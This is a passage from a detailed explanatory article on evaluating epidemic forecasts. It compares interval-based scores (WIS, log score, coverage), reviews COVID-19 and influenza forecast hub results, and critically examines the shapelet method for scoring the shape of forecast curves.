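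A's value would be 1.2 without B in the comparison, but it is 1.10 because the calculation also uses both models' results against B. A model's relative WIS can therefore change when another team joins or leaves, even if its own forecasts stay the same. This doesn't happen if every model forecasts every target, because relative WIS is then the model's average WIS divided by the reference's.

The meaning of a relative WIS also depends on the reference model. Cramer and colleagues used the hub's baseline, Adiga and colleagues used ARIMA, Becker and colleagues used a copy of the European hub's ensemble, and *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* used FluSight's median ensemble. A relative WIS of 0.95 is modest against a baseline that predicts no change, but better against an ensemble that already beats most models.

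Relative WIS doesn't remove the effect of a location's size, because each ratio still compares averages of raw scores. Cramer and colleagues therefore left national forecasts out of their overall averages. Bracher and colleagues note that longer horizons can also dominate the averages, since scores at those horizons tend to vary more.

### Where the log score and WIS disagree

The two scores differ most when an outcome falls far from what a team expected. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with their hospital example, in which 190 beds turn out to be needed. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27.

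| | F | G | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 | F |
| WIS (lower is better) | 103.9 | 87.8 | G |

F scores slightly better on the log score because its spread is wider, while G scores better on WIS because most of its quantiles are closer to 190. G is the more useful forecast for a planner.

The CRPS and the log score also penalize overconfidence differently. Suppose a forecaster's real uncertainty is a bell curve. If she reports half the correct standard deviation, her expected CRPS gets worse by about 8% and her expected log score falls by 0.81. If she reports twice the correct standard deviation, her expected CRPS gets worse by about 16% and her expected log score falls by 0.32. The log score thus penalizes overconfidence more than excess caution, while the CRPS penalizes both only mildly. Even if she claims complete certainty about the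 median, her expected CRPS is only 41% worse than if she had reported her real uncertainty.

Bracher and colleagues scored 26 models from the 2016/17 influenza challenge in several ways, averaging over weeks, places and horizons. WIS and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly, so 23 quantiles were enough to approximate the CRPS well. WIS agreed only moderately with the log score, partly because it penalized the two overconfident FluOutlook models much less.

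WIS agreed closely with the multibin log score. A distance-based score may therefore give much of the credit for near misses that CDC wanted, without giving forecasters an incentive to exaggerate.

The comparison covers a single season of a fairly predictable disease, and the forecasts were originally in bins. It doesn't show how far the rankings would have diverged in a pandemic, when more outcomes fall in the tails. Bracher and colleagues chose WIS partly because they expected such outcomes to be more common for COVID-19 deaths than for seasonal influenza, which was one of their main reasons. WIS also needs neither a floor nor assumptions about the tails, and one very bad forecast affects it only in proportion to how far the forecast was from the outcome.

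Bracher and colleagues accept that the CRPS may seem lenient in some settings, and they call for more study of what forecast users prefer. There is still a strong practical case for using the WIS at a hub that collects quantiles.

### Four curves, scored a week at a time

WIS can also score the four example forecasts over the whole month. Suppose Flat keeps the intervals above in every week, and the other teams use Overshoot's proportions. Those teams' 50% intervals then run from the median divided by 1.25 to the median times 1.25, and their 95% intervals from half the median to twice the median.

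| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average WIS | Inside 50% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10.5 | 24.5 | 48.5 | 94.5 | 44.5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Overshoot | 15.0 | 40.5 | 83.2 | 150.0 | 72.2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Parallel | 13.4 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 26.9 | 19.6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Zigzag | 13.4 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Coverage can't distinguish Flat, which shows no wave, from Overshoot, which shows a steep one, or Parallel from Zigzag. WIS distinguishes the forecasts in both pairs, but it ranks the four in the same order as MAE, with Zigzag first despite its false peaks and Flat ahead of Overshoot. With Flat as the reference, the relative WIS is 1.62 for Overshoot, 0.44 for Parallel and 0.38 for Zigzag.

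Zigzag scores better than Parallel for the same reason as under MAE, and also because its lower medians in weeks 2 and 4 come with narrower intervals. The two would tie under a later variant of WIS that uses log-transformed counts. WIS does not penalize Zigzag's false peaks, because it scores each week separately and then averages the results.

Each interval covers a single week, so the intervals together don't determine the shape of a curve. Parallel's 50% intervals are about 182 to 285 for week 3 and 230 to 360 for week 4. Admissions could rise from 190 to 350 or fall from 280 to 235 and stay within both intervals. Like the log score, the WIS doesn't depend on how a team links one week to the next.

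Bracher and colleagues were aware of this limit when they recommended WIS. They point out that forecasts made on the same day for several horizons depend on each other, which complicates tests of whether one model is better than another. They suggest treating the horizons as one path forecast and assessing them jointly, with methods that other fields already use. They also note that separate weekly forecasts often describe peak demand for care poorly, and propose forecasting the highest weekly count within a moving window.

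## What the scores recorded in the COVID-19 and influenza hubs, 2020 to 2026

From 2020 onward, hubs in the United States and Europe scored millions of forecasts with WIS and interval coverage. Their ensembles usually had better average scores than a forecast of no change, but many individual models did not. Forecasts tended to do worst when an epidemic was growing or shrinking quickly.

### The forecast of no change

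The median of the hubs' baseline forecast repeats the last observed value at every horizon, like Flat in the example from the first section. The width of its intervals depends on how much past counts changed from week to week. The baseline uses no information about transmission, variants or the time of year.

A flat forecast, which repeats the latest count, is hard to beat on average because large changes are concentrated in a few weeks. Suppose that in a 20-week season the count changes by 5 in 16 of the weeks and by 40 in the other four. One week ahead, the flat forecast has a mean absolute error of 12. A model that predicts half of each large change has an error of 20 in those four weeks. But if its error is 12 in the other 16 weeks, its mean absolute error is 13.6, so it ranks below the flat forecast even though the flat forecast missed every large change.

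Cramer and colleagues note that extreme turning points are rare in real data compared with weeks in which a trend continues or changes only slightly. But a continuing trend isn't necessarily flat, so the baseline's strength depends on the period. For this reason, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022) used more than one baseline in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. One was flat, and another extended the latest weekly growth or decline whenever the last three counts had moved steadily in one direction.

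In November and early December 2020, German cases were on a plateau and most models struggled to beat the flat baseline. From January to April 2021, when cases fell and rose for long stretches, the average WIS for forecasts of German cases two weeks ahead was 17,330 for the flat baseline, 14,679 for the extrapolating baseline and 12,734 for the ensemble. The ensemble was 27% better than the flat baseline but only 13% better than the extrapolating one. A relative WIS therefore depends partly on how well the baseline suits the period being scored.

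### Deaths, cases and hospital admissions

The share of models that beat the flat baseline varied widely in the US evaluations.

| Forecasts | Period | Models compared | Models that beat the baseline | Ensemble's relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | April 2020 to October 2021 | 28 | 18 | 0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases, by state | July 2020 to December 2021 | 22 | 7 | Below 1 |
| Influenza admissions | 2021–22 | 23 | 6 | 0.82 |
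| Influenza admissions | 2022–23 | 18 | 12 | 0.77 |
| Influenza admissions | 2023–24 | 28 | 19 | Below 1 |

The figures for deaths come from Cramer and colleagues, who evaluated 556,050 predictions. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams, 9.4 million of them for counties. They write in the abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline, but in their results only 7 of 22 models did so for states and 11 for the nation.

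The first two influenza rows come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. Both rows include the ensemble among the models that beat the baseline, and the baseline itself in the total. Of the submitted models alone, 5 of 21 beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 11 of 16 did in 2022–23. The last row comes from CDC's report on 2023–24, which used log-transformed counts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

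The rise from 6 models to 12 doesn't prove that influenza forecasting improved. In 2022–23, national admissions climbed steeply to 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January. A flat forecast does badly in such a season, which may explain part of the rise.

Deaths were easier to predict than cases. People die some weeks after they test positive, so forecasters can see a turn in cases before it reaches deaths. Cases have no early signal as reliable as this. The European COVID-19 hub collected forecasts of both from 48 models for 32 countries over 52 weeks. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that the ensemble's median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead for cases, but only from 0.69 to 0.76 for deaths.

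Sherratt and colleagues link the decline for cases to the short time between one infection and the next, typically less than a week for COVID-19. A four-week forecast therefore spans several rounds of infection, and a prediction of cases more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing stay stable throughout.

### How an ensemble can score well and lose the peak

Across all targets, the European ensemble had a median relative WIS of 0.71, while the median for the other models was 1.04, slightly worse than predicting no change. In 2023–24, FluSight's ensemble beat 27 of 28 models. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25 in Europe, when the RespiCast ensemble also beat the baseline and individual models in most countries and rounds.

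*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons between 2014/15 and 2024/25. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, but no single type of model was consistently best. Teams that had participated for more years tended to be more accurate, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Experience may have helped them, but teams with poor models may also have dropped out sooner.

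Most of these hubs built their ensembles by taking the median of the models' forecasts for each week and quantile. This protects the ensemble from a few wild forecasts, but it can also erase a peak that every model predicts. Suppose three models each predict a peak of 200 admissions in one of the next three weeks and 100 in the other two, but each puts the peak in a different week. The median is 100 in every week, so the ensemble is flat. If the real peak comes in week 2, one model is exactly right and the other two each have a mean absolute error of 67. The ensemble's error is 33, so it scores better than two of the three models, even though none of them predicted a flat curve.

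Real ensembles show a milder version of this. The FluSight evaluation of 2021 to 2023 reports that most ensembles predict too little activity in steep rises and too much in steep declines, especially when the peak's timing is uncertain. Among forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths, the ensemble ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Its four-week forecasts were worst in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models beat it.

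### Scores during surges and declines

Coverage fell sharply during surges. In the US case forecasts, 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021. For the ensemble forecasts in that release, reported cases were outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

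Influenza forecasts had the same problem. Over the whole 2022–23 season, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. In the worst weeks, coverage fell to 29% and 15%. The season's averages don't show that the intervals missed the outcome in most states at once.

In 2023–24, the ensemble's 50% interval missed the start of the national rise in admissions in November and the decline from the peak in January. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so these misses alone don't show poor calibration. But neither miss is visible in the ensemble's good average score for the season.

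Lopez and colleagues sorted weeks into four phases, increasing, peak, decreasing and nadir (low point), using estimates of how many people each infected person was infecting at the time. After adjusting for the number of cases, they compared each model's WIS in each phase with the baseline's average over all phases. Most models did better than this average at peaks and nadirs, and worse while cases were rising or falling.

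Only two models, the hub's ensemble and another ensemble called LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline in every phase. Submissions from LNQ-ens1 ended in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

A flat forecast beat most models when cases were rising or falling, which Lopez and colleagues attribute to its wider intervals. The two-interval WIS from the previous section reproduces the effect. In these three forecasts for week 4 of the example, the last observed count is 100 and the outcome is 240.

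| | Flat, wide intervals | Rising, narrow intervals | Rising, wide intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| 50% interval | 60 to 160 | 120 to 140 | 90 to 190 |
| 95% interval | 20 to 260 | 105 to 155 | 50 to 290 |
| WIS | 72.4 | 98.5 | 54.4 |

The narrow rising forecast has the right direction and a better median than the flat one, but it scores worse because its intervals are too narrow. With the same median and wider intervals, it would have scored better than the flat forecast. So when a model scores worse than the baseline during a surge, the cause may be the width of its intervals rather than its trend.

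The median forecasts were often wrong too. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* reports that they tended to be too low when cases were rising and too high when cases were falling, as with forecasts of US deaths.

### What counts as a phase

The results of a phase analysis depend on how evaluators define the phases. In Delphi's review of the 2024/25 influenza season, scores were about twice as bad in the peak phase as in the rising and falling phases, but Lopez and colleagues had found that case forecasts did relatively well at peaks.

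Part of the difference may arise because WIS grows with the counts, and most counts in Delphi's peak phase are higher than those in the other phases. Dividing by population, as Delphi also does, doesn't remove this effect, because a state's population is the same in every phase. Delphi's peak phase can also include a steep rise and a steep fall, which Lopez and colleagues would have put in other phases.

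Scores for a phase can also reflect a particular wave. In *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025) predicted how much recent COVID-19 figures would change as late reports arrived, rather than forecasting future weeks. They similarly split their WIS by trend, which they labelled "up" if the weekly average had risen by at least 25% from the week before, "down" if it had fallen by at least 25%, and "flat" otherwise.

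Tang and colleagues' predictions of the share of insurance claims related to COVID-19 were best in flat periods. In the first week after a date, before most late reports had arrived, they were worst in down periods. The paper notes that the down periods were mostly the end of the Omicron wave, while the up periods included the rise of both Delta and Omicron. The poor scores may therefore reflect Omicron's unusual reporting patterns more than declines in general.

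Average scores within a phase are also uncertain. In Delphi's influenza results, the standard deviation of the scores was often double the mean. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* likewise found that a few very large errors heavily influenced average WIS.

Scoring only the turning points creates a further problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If an epidemic turns in 4 of 40 weeks, a model that predicts a turn every week will catch all four, and its 36 false alarms won't affect a ranking based only on those four weeks.

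Selecting weeks this way also makes a proper score improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that admissions will rise to 150 and a 70% chance that they will stay at 100. If the hub scores only the weeks in which admissions rise, she gets the best expected score by predicting 150 with certainty. A hub can avoid this by using only information available on the forecast date to choose the weeks, but then it can't select exactly the weeks in which a turn occurred. Phase scores are useful for diagnosing a model's problems, but hubs shouldn't use them to pick the winner of a contest.

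### Two turns in early 2021

In the German and Polish study, WIS treated two successful predictions of a turn very differently.

German cases began to rise again in late February 2021 as the Alpha variant spread. Among the forecasts made on February 15, only those from ITWW-county_repro, which extrapolates recent growth in each county, showed an upturn, though a slower one than occurred. Yet over the 12 weeks of the study, this model had the worst average WIS for German cases two weeks ahead, at 25,851, against 17,330 for the flat baseline. None of its 50% intervals and only 17% of its 95% intervals contained the outcome. Earlier in the decline, it had also predicted turns that didn't happen, so it may have predicted the February upturn partly because it tended to predict change.

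In Poland, cases peaked in the week ending April 3. Two detailed simulations built by Polish teams, MOCOS-agent1 and ICM-agentModel, predicted the downturn well, while the ensemble and most other models forecast a continued rise. MOCOS-agent1's two-week-ahead forecasts had an average WIS of 11,380, compared with 16,241 for the ensemble and 22,709 for the flat baseline. Bracher and colleagues attribute much of the two simulations' success at longer horizons to predicting this downturn.

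A correctly predicted turn can therefore improve a model's average WIS, but overconfidence or errors in other weeks can outweigh that gain. Each average covers only 12 forecasts, so one turn affected it much more than it would affect an average over a longer period.

### Were the models at fault, or the score?

These results can be read as evidence that the scores worked. In the early Omicron wave, WIS for US case forecasts reached its highest level and coverage fell sharply, so existing measures were enough to show that those forecasts had failed. On this view, the fault lies in the models or in the limited predictability of epidemics.

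The models left out important causes of change. Only two teams forecasting German cases explicitly included the Alpha variant, and only from March 1, after the rise had begun. Of the 26 models in the US case evaluation, three assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Even better models may be unable to predict turning points precisely. Bracher and colleagues cite theoretical work by Castro and colleagues (2020), whose title states their conclusion: *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*. A small change in one weekly count can remove the turn from a forecast. Suppose weekly cases were 70, 100 and 130, so the weekly growth factor fell from 1.43 to 1.30. If it keeps falling by the same amount each week, cases will peak in two weeks at about 159 and drop to 114 by week 4. If the middle count were 3% lower,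 at 97, the growth factor would fall only from 1.39 to 1.34. Continuing that decline would give 293 cases in week 4, with cases still rising.

This extrapolation is cruder than most forecasting models, and the Polish peak shows that some turns are predictable. The two successful teams later explained that they had anticipated the tighter restrictions introduced on March 27 and had considered seasonal effects. On January 4, 2021, the ensemble also predicted a downturn in German deaths two weeks before it happened, although it predicted a rise again the next week after an unexpectedly high count. The evidence supports a short horizon for case forecasts, but it doesn't show that turns are generally unpredictable.

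A poor score at a turning point also doesn't show what the forecast got wrong. Suppose cases rise to 200 and then fall to 150. One team predicted 100 and another predicted 200, so both missed by 50. The first team expected the fall but overestimated it, while the second expected no change. Splitting WIS into its parts would show that the first forecast was too low and the second too high, but not which team had predicted a fall.

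Some results from the hubs support this second reading. Lopez and colleagues report that in many of the periods with the worst scores, the US ensemble and other models had predicted possible or probable increases or decreases, but not at the rate that occurred. Because the phase averages contained no information about timing, Delphi looked at plots of a few forecasts and concluded that its influenza models had gone wrong mainly by predicting the downturn far too early.

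The two readings are compatible. WIS and coverage are enough to show that forecasts got worse in fast-changing periods, that their intervals were too narrow and that case forecasts lost value quickly as the horizon lengthened. These scores don't measure how often a team got the direction right, so finding that out requires going back to the forecasts, as Srivastava and colleagues did when they re-scored US hub forecasts by shape.

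Lopez and colleagues used a simpler check of direction. They labelled a forecast "increasing" if its whole 50% interval was above the last observed count, which means at least a 75% predicted chance of a rise, and "decreasing" if the whole interval was below it. Only a minority of forecasts for increasing and decreasing phases had the matching label. "Increasing" forecasts were most common for peak weeks, which the researchers took as a sign that models had predicted continued growth past the peak.

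That inference may not hold, because the check compares each future week with the last observed count, not the week before it. If the last observed count is 100 and the next three weeks bring 150, 200 and 180 cases, a perfect and confident forecast would count as "increasing" in all three weeks, including the third, when cases fall from their peak.

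## Shapelets, 2022: a score for the shape itself

In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a score that compares the shape of a predicted curve with the shape of the observed curve. The score evaluates all four weeks of a forecast together and largely ignores the curve's height. They used it to re-score forecasts from the US COVID-19 hub.

### The surge and the flat line

Overshoot and Flat illustrate their argument in the running example. A model that predicts every surge but overstates its size can have a higher MAE than a model that always predicts no change, although only the first gives any warning of a surge.

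The flat forecast beats a model that overstates a rise only when the predicted rise is more than twice the true one. Suppose the count rises by r above the last observed value and the model predicted a rise of k × r, with k above 1. The flat forecast misses by r and the model misses by (k − 1) × r, which is the larger error when k is greater than 2. Overshoot's predicted rises are between 2.5 and 2.9 times the true ones. A model that overstated every rise by half would miss by half as much as the flat forecast. The argument therefore concerns forecasts that get the direction right and the size badly wrong.

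Flat forecasts sometimes beat serious models. *Fusing meteorological factors and baidu search index with an adapted deformtime model* compares forecasts of influenza-like illness in Beijing. In the peak weeks, a no-change forecast had the lowest MAE, at 0.78 percentage points, against 1.83 for the runner-up, a seasonal time-series model. But there were only five peak weeks, and they lay on a plateau, where a no-change forecast has close to the right shape, so the result is not evidence that MAE rewards a forecast with the wrong trend.

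Srivastava and colleagues also want a score for shape because late reports distort individual counts. A forecast can be closer to the true number of infections than the published count is and still lose points. The general direction over four weeks is less sensitive to this noise. Numerical ranges can also put readers off. In October 2021, CDC announced that between 210,000 and 870,000 new COVID-19 cases were likely in the last full week of the month. The models behind that range predicted the same trend, though their numbers differed. The researchers still find numerical forecasts very valuable for judging the burden, and they offer the shape score as an addition.

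### Was it the first?

To their knowledge, no method existed for comparing the shapes of predicted trends in infectious disease. This is true only in a narrow sense.

CDC had scored onset and peak forecasts since 2013, and Tabataba and colleagues had added features such as the take-off and the speed of the rise. These scores reward parts of a curve's shape, but they judge one date or number at a time. Most also need a whole season, so they can't be applied to a four-week forecast of a COVID-19 wave. Tabataba and colleagues had written that defining a good distance between a predicted and an observed epidemic curve was "still a challenge", and shapelets were meant to fill that gap.

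Other researchers had used correlation. The Pearson correlation between two curves is 1 if they have the same shape in the strict sense from the first section, and −1 if one has the other's shape turned upside down. *A systematic review of studies on forecasting the dynamics of influenza outbreaks* (Nsoesie, Brownstein and colleagues, 2013) found 16 studies, three of which judged forecasts of daily or weekly influenza activity by correlation. The oldest dates from 1992. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.935, depending on the length of the forecast. The review cautions that a correlation doesn't measure how close the predictions are to the observed values, though for a score of shape this is an advantage.

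Correlation is much less informative when it is calculated across a whole season. *Medication Sales and Syndromic Surveillance, France*, for example, correlated all the one-week-ahead forecasts from the 2003–04 influenza season with the outcomes, then did the same for the two- and three-week-ahead forecasts. Any method that follows the season with a short delay does well on this test. Even a flat forecast does well, because a season of flat forecasts is the observed curve shifted by a week or more.

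Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) quantify this effect in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. They estimated the current week's influenza activity in the United States from 2009 to 2015. Copying the previous week's value had a correlation of 0.961 with the truth, not far below the 0.986 of their model, ARGO. For week-to-week changes, copying had a correlation of only 0.436, compared with 0.758 for ARGO.

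In the 2011–12 season, ARGO and an earlier search-based method ranked in opposite order on accuracy and movement. ARGO's RMSE was about a fifth lower than that of copying, while the earlier method's was twice that of copying. Yet the earlier method's weekly changes had a correlation of 0.51 with the true changes, compared with 0.29 for ARGO's. So researchers were scoring the movement of influenza estimates seven years before shapelets. Srivastava and colleagues added a way to compare the curve inside a single multi-week forecast with the curve that followed, and a way to handle flat curves, for which correlation fails.

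### Six reference shapes

The method compares each curve with a short list of reference shapes, called shapelets. Data miners had used the word since 2009 for distinctive patterns that an algorithm finds in a set of time series. Here the researchers choose the shapes themselves, to match words a health official might use.

| Shapelet | Values over four weeks | Course of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Rises faster and faster |
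| Stable increase | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rises steadily |
| Near peak | −1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 | Rises more and more slowly |
| Past peak | −1, −2, −4, −8 | Falls faster and faster |
| Stable decrease | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Falls steadily |
| Flat | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Doesn't change |

Srivastava and colleagues decided against the simpler method of giving each forecast and each outcome one of these six labels and counting the matches, because it treats all mistakes alike. If a surge occurs, a forecast of a stable increase is nearly right, but it would score the same as a forecast of a stable decrease.

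They instead calculate how similar a curve is to each of the six shapes. The result is a list of six numbers, the curve's shapelet-space representation. For the five shapes that move, the similarity is based on the Pearson correlation between the curve x and the shapelet s,

corr(x, s) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σ (sₜ − s̄)² )

where x̄ and s̄ are the averages over the four weeks.

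Correlation doesn't work for flat or nearly flat curves, so the method first measures how flat a curve is. Let m be the average size of its weekly steps, ignoring their signs:

m = ( |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + |x₄ − x₃| ) / 3

The flatness φ is 1 if m is at or below a threshold m₀, and otherwise

φ = exp( −β × (m − m₀) )

so it shrinks towards zero as the steps get larger. The constant β sets how quickly. The six similarities are then

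2φ − 1 for the flat shapelet, and (1 − φ) × corr(x, s) for each of the others

A perfectly flat curve scores 1 for the flat shape and 0 for every other shape. A steep curve scores nearly −1 for the flat shape and, for each other shape, nearly its full correlation with that shape.

To score a forecast x against an outcome y, the method takes the cosine of the angle between their representations f(x) and f(y):

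score = Σ fᵢ(x) × fᵢ(y) / ( √Σ fᵢ(x)² × √Σ fᵢ(y)² )

The score is 1 if the two lists of six numbers are proportional, and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs. Srivastava and colleagues preferred it to an ordinary distance because it always lies between −1 and 1.

The representation also gives a new way to combine models. The ensemble of shapes converts each model's curve into its six numbers and then averages those, instead of taking the mean or median of the predicted counts in each week.

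### What the theorems guarantee

Three theorems connect the representation with the strict definition of shape. For the five moving shapelets, with plain correlation as the similarity, two curves get the same representation if and only if one is a slid and stretched copy of the other. The second theorem extends this to near matches, so two curves get almost the same representation if and only if they have almost the same pattern. The third also accounts for flatness, so two curves are close if both are almost flat, or if neither is and their patterns nearly match.

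The proofs require at least three independent shapelets for a four-week forecast, besides the flat one. Subtracting a curve's average from each of its four values gives four numbers that add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. Each correlation with a shapelet gives one equation, so solving for those three numbers takes three independent shapelets. The list above has five shapes that aren't flat, but "past peak" is "surge" upside down and "stable decrease" is "stable increase" upside down, so exactly three are independent.

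Two shapelets besides the flat one would not be enough. Suppose they were a stable increase and a symmetric peak of 1, 2, 2, 1. The curves 170, 290, 110, 230 and 230, 110, 290, 170 both have a correlation of zero with both shapes, so they would get the same representation even though they move in opposite directions every week. A follow-up paper, *DTW+S* (Srivastava, 2023), proves that a forecast of w weeks needs w − 1 independent shapelets plus the flat one, and that these are enough.

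### The four forecasts in shapelet space

Scoring the running example requires a scale for flatness. In their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues set m₀ to 0 and chose β so that

φ = 0.1^(m/θ)

where θ is the size of weekly step at which flatness has dropped to 0.1. Let θ be 40 admissions here. The observed wave rises by 30, 40 and 50 between its four weeks, so m is 40 and φ is 0.1. Its similarity to flat is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, and its correlation of 0.98 with a surge shrinks to 0.89. The table leaves out "past peak" and "stable decrease", which have the same values as "surge" and "stable increase" with the opposite sign.

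| | Average step | Surge | Stable increase | Near peak | Flat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 40 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 | −0.80 | |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.38 |
| Overshoot | 117 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parallel | 48 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | −0.87 | 1.00 |
| Zigzag | 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.89 | 0.99 |

As its designers intended, the score ranks Overshoot above Flat, reversing their order under MAE, the log score and WIS. Overshoot gets an almost perfect score for predicting the surge, while Flat gets a negative one. Parallel also rightly gets credit for matching the pattern exactly.

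The shapelet score fails on Zigzag, giving 0.99 to a forecast that shows two peaks in a month when admissions only rose. Ordinary correlation between forecast and outcome, the measure used in the older influenza studies, would have revealed the mismatch. It rounds to 1.00 for Overshoot and Parallel but is only 0.72 for Zigzag.

Zigzag avoids a low score mainly because all the moving shapelets are monotone, meaning they only rise or only fall. The three rising shapes are very similar. Even "surge" and "near peak", which bend in opposite directions, have a correlation of 0.84. When a curve wobbles on its way up, its similarity to all three drops by roughly the same proportion. Zigzag's values for them are all about 20 to 30% lower than the observed wave's. The cosine then removes most of this difference because it compares only the proportions within each list.

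The theorems don't prevent this, because they only loosely limit how different two curves with similar representations can be. To compare patterns, the proof rescales each curve so that its average is 0 and its squares add up to 1. The distance between two rescaled curves is then at most 28.71 times the distance between their representations. But two rescaled curves can never be more than 2 apart. If their representations are 0.07 apart, the limit is 0.07 × 28.71, or about 2, which any two rescaled curves meet, however different their shapes.

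The large constant comes from one pattern, the zigzag −1, 3, −3, 1. Adding one unit of a steady rise to a rescaled curve moves its representation by about 2.2, while adding one unit of this zigzag moves it by only 0.07. The two curves from the previous section, 170, 290, 110, 230 and 230, 110, 290, 170, consist only of this zigzag around an average of 200. If one is the forecast and the other the outcome, the forecast gets the direction of every step wrong but still scores 0.99. Nearly all of that score comes from the flat shapelet, since both curves are about equally unlike a flat line.

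Real epidemic curves seldom jump about like this, but they do change direction. Suppose admissions go 100, 200, 200, 100 and a team predicted 200, 100, 100, 200, a trough in place of a peak. With the same θ, the forecast scores 0.61. No shapelet in the list changes direction, so the score mostly reflects that both curves are steep. The method is much better at telling a rise from a fall, and gives about −0.65 when a steep steady rise is scored against an equally steep fall.

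### Re-scoring the US hub

Srivastava and colleagues applied the score to the US hub's point forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths, one to four weeks ahead, for the states and the nation. They compared the forecasts with counts from Johns Hopkins University, smoothed with a three-week moving average. They set θ for each series to its largest average step in any four-week stretch up to June 28, 2020. They chose that date because the states had already seen an upswing by then.

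The 2022 paper compared an ensemble of shapes with the hub's own ensemble, which combined the numerical forecasts first and was then converted into a shape. It also separated weeks when the trend was changing from the other weeks. The trend counted as changing if the cosine between that week's observed shape and the previous week's was negative.

| Average score, all states | Ensemble of shapes | Hub ensemble |
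|---|---|---|
| Cases, all weeks | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Cases, trend changing | 0.42 | −0.025 |
| Cases, trend continuing | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Deaths, all weeks | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Deaths, trend changing | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Deaths, trend continuing | 0.66 | 0.60 |

When the trend in cases was changing, the hub ensemble scored about zero. This fits the evidence from WIS and coverage that case forecasts did badly in fast-moving periods. It also shows that the forecast direction was often wrong, which WIS and coverage do not measure. For deaths, where turns are easier to foresee, the ensemble still scored 0.55. The averages for cases imply that only about one week in ten counted as changing, so the most striking gap in the table is based on a small part of the data.

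Srivastava and colleagues conclude that individual models often contain information about a coming turn, and that averaging their numbers destroys it. This is plausible, but the ensemble of shapes has another advantage. Suppose half the models predict 100, 200, 300, 400 and the other half predict 400, 300, 200, 100. The median is 250 in every week. With θ at 40, this flat line scores −0.42 whichever half is right. In the ensemble of shapes, the similarities to rising and falling shapes cancel out, but every model predicts a curve that isn't flat. That shared prediction is enough for a score of 0.42 in either case.

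The hypothetical ensemble gets a high score for predicting that the count will change a lot, without predicting the direction. Some of the real ensemble's lead when trends were changing may have the same source, but the averages can't show how much. A warning of a large change in an unknown direction has some use, but an official would be mistaken to read 0.42 as skill at predicting direction.

The researchers also tested whether agreement between models, measured as the average score between all pairs, shows when a forecast is reliable. Agreement often stayed high even when the models' numbers differed, and it tended to fall when the trend was shifting. For case forecasts, it exceeded 0.25 in about 60% of the weeks and states. In that group, the worst score for the ensemble of shapes was close to 0.25, while the hub ensemble's worst was close to −1. This may be the most practical result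 in the paper, because an official can calculate agreement on the day of the forecast. However, the result applies to the ensemble of shapes, which is a list of similarities and can't be drawn as a curve or converted into a number of hospital beds.

### Limits of the score

The method uses only point forecasts, so a team that gives a 45% chance of a surge and a team that thinks a surge is impossible get the same score if their median curves match. The hub's quantiles describe each week separately, and Srivastava and colleagues left them for future work.

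The paper also doesn't prove that the score is proper, and the score can reward a forecaster for reporting something she doesn't believe. Suppose she thinks that only two sequences are possible, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 400, 300, 200, 100, and that they are equally likely. Here are her expected scores, with θ at 40.

| Forecast submitted | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 (the average of the two) | −0.42 |
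| 100, 200, 300, 400 (one of the two) | 0.17 |
| 200, 400, 100, 300 (neither) | 0.41 |

She does best by forecasting a wild zigzag that she is sure won't occur. It resembles neither a rise nor a fall, so it loses little in either case, and it gets credit for not being flat. The zigzag would remain her best choice until she thought either a rise or a fall had about a 65% chance. A hub that ranked teams by this score would therefore encourage useless forecasts. The score is safer as a diagnostic for forecasts that teams made with another score in mind, which is how Srivastava and colleagues used it.

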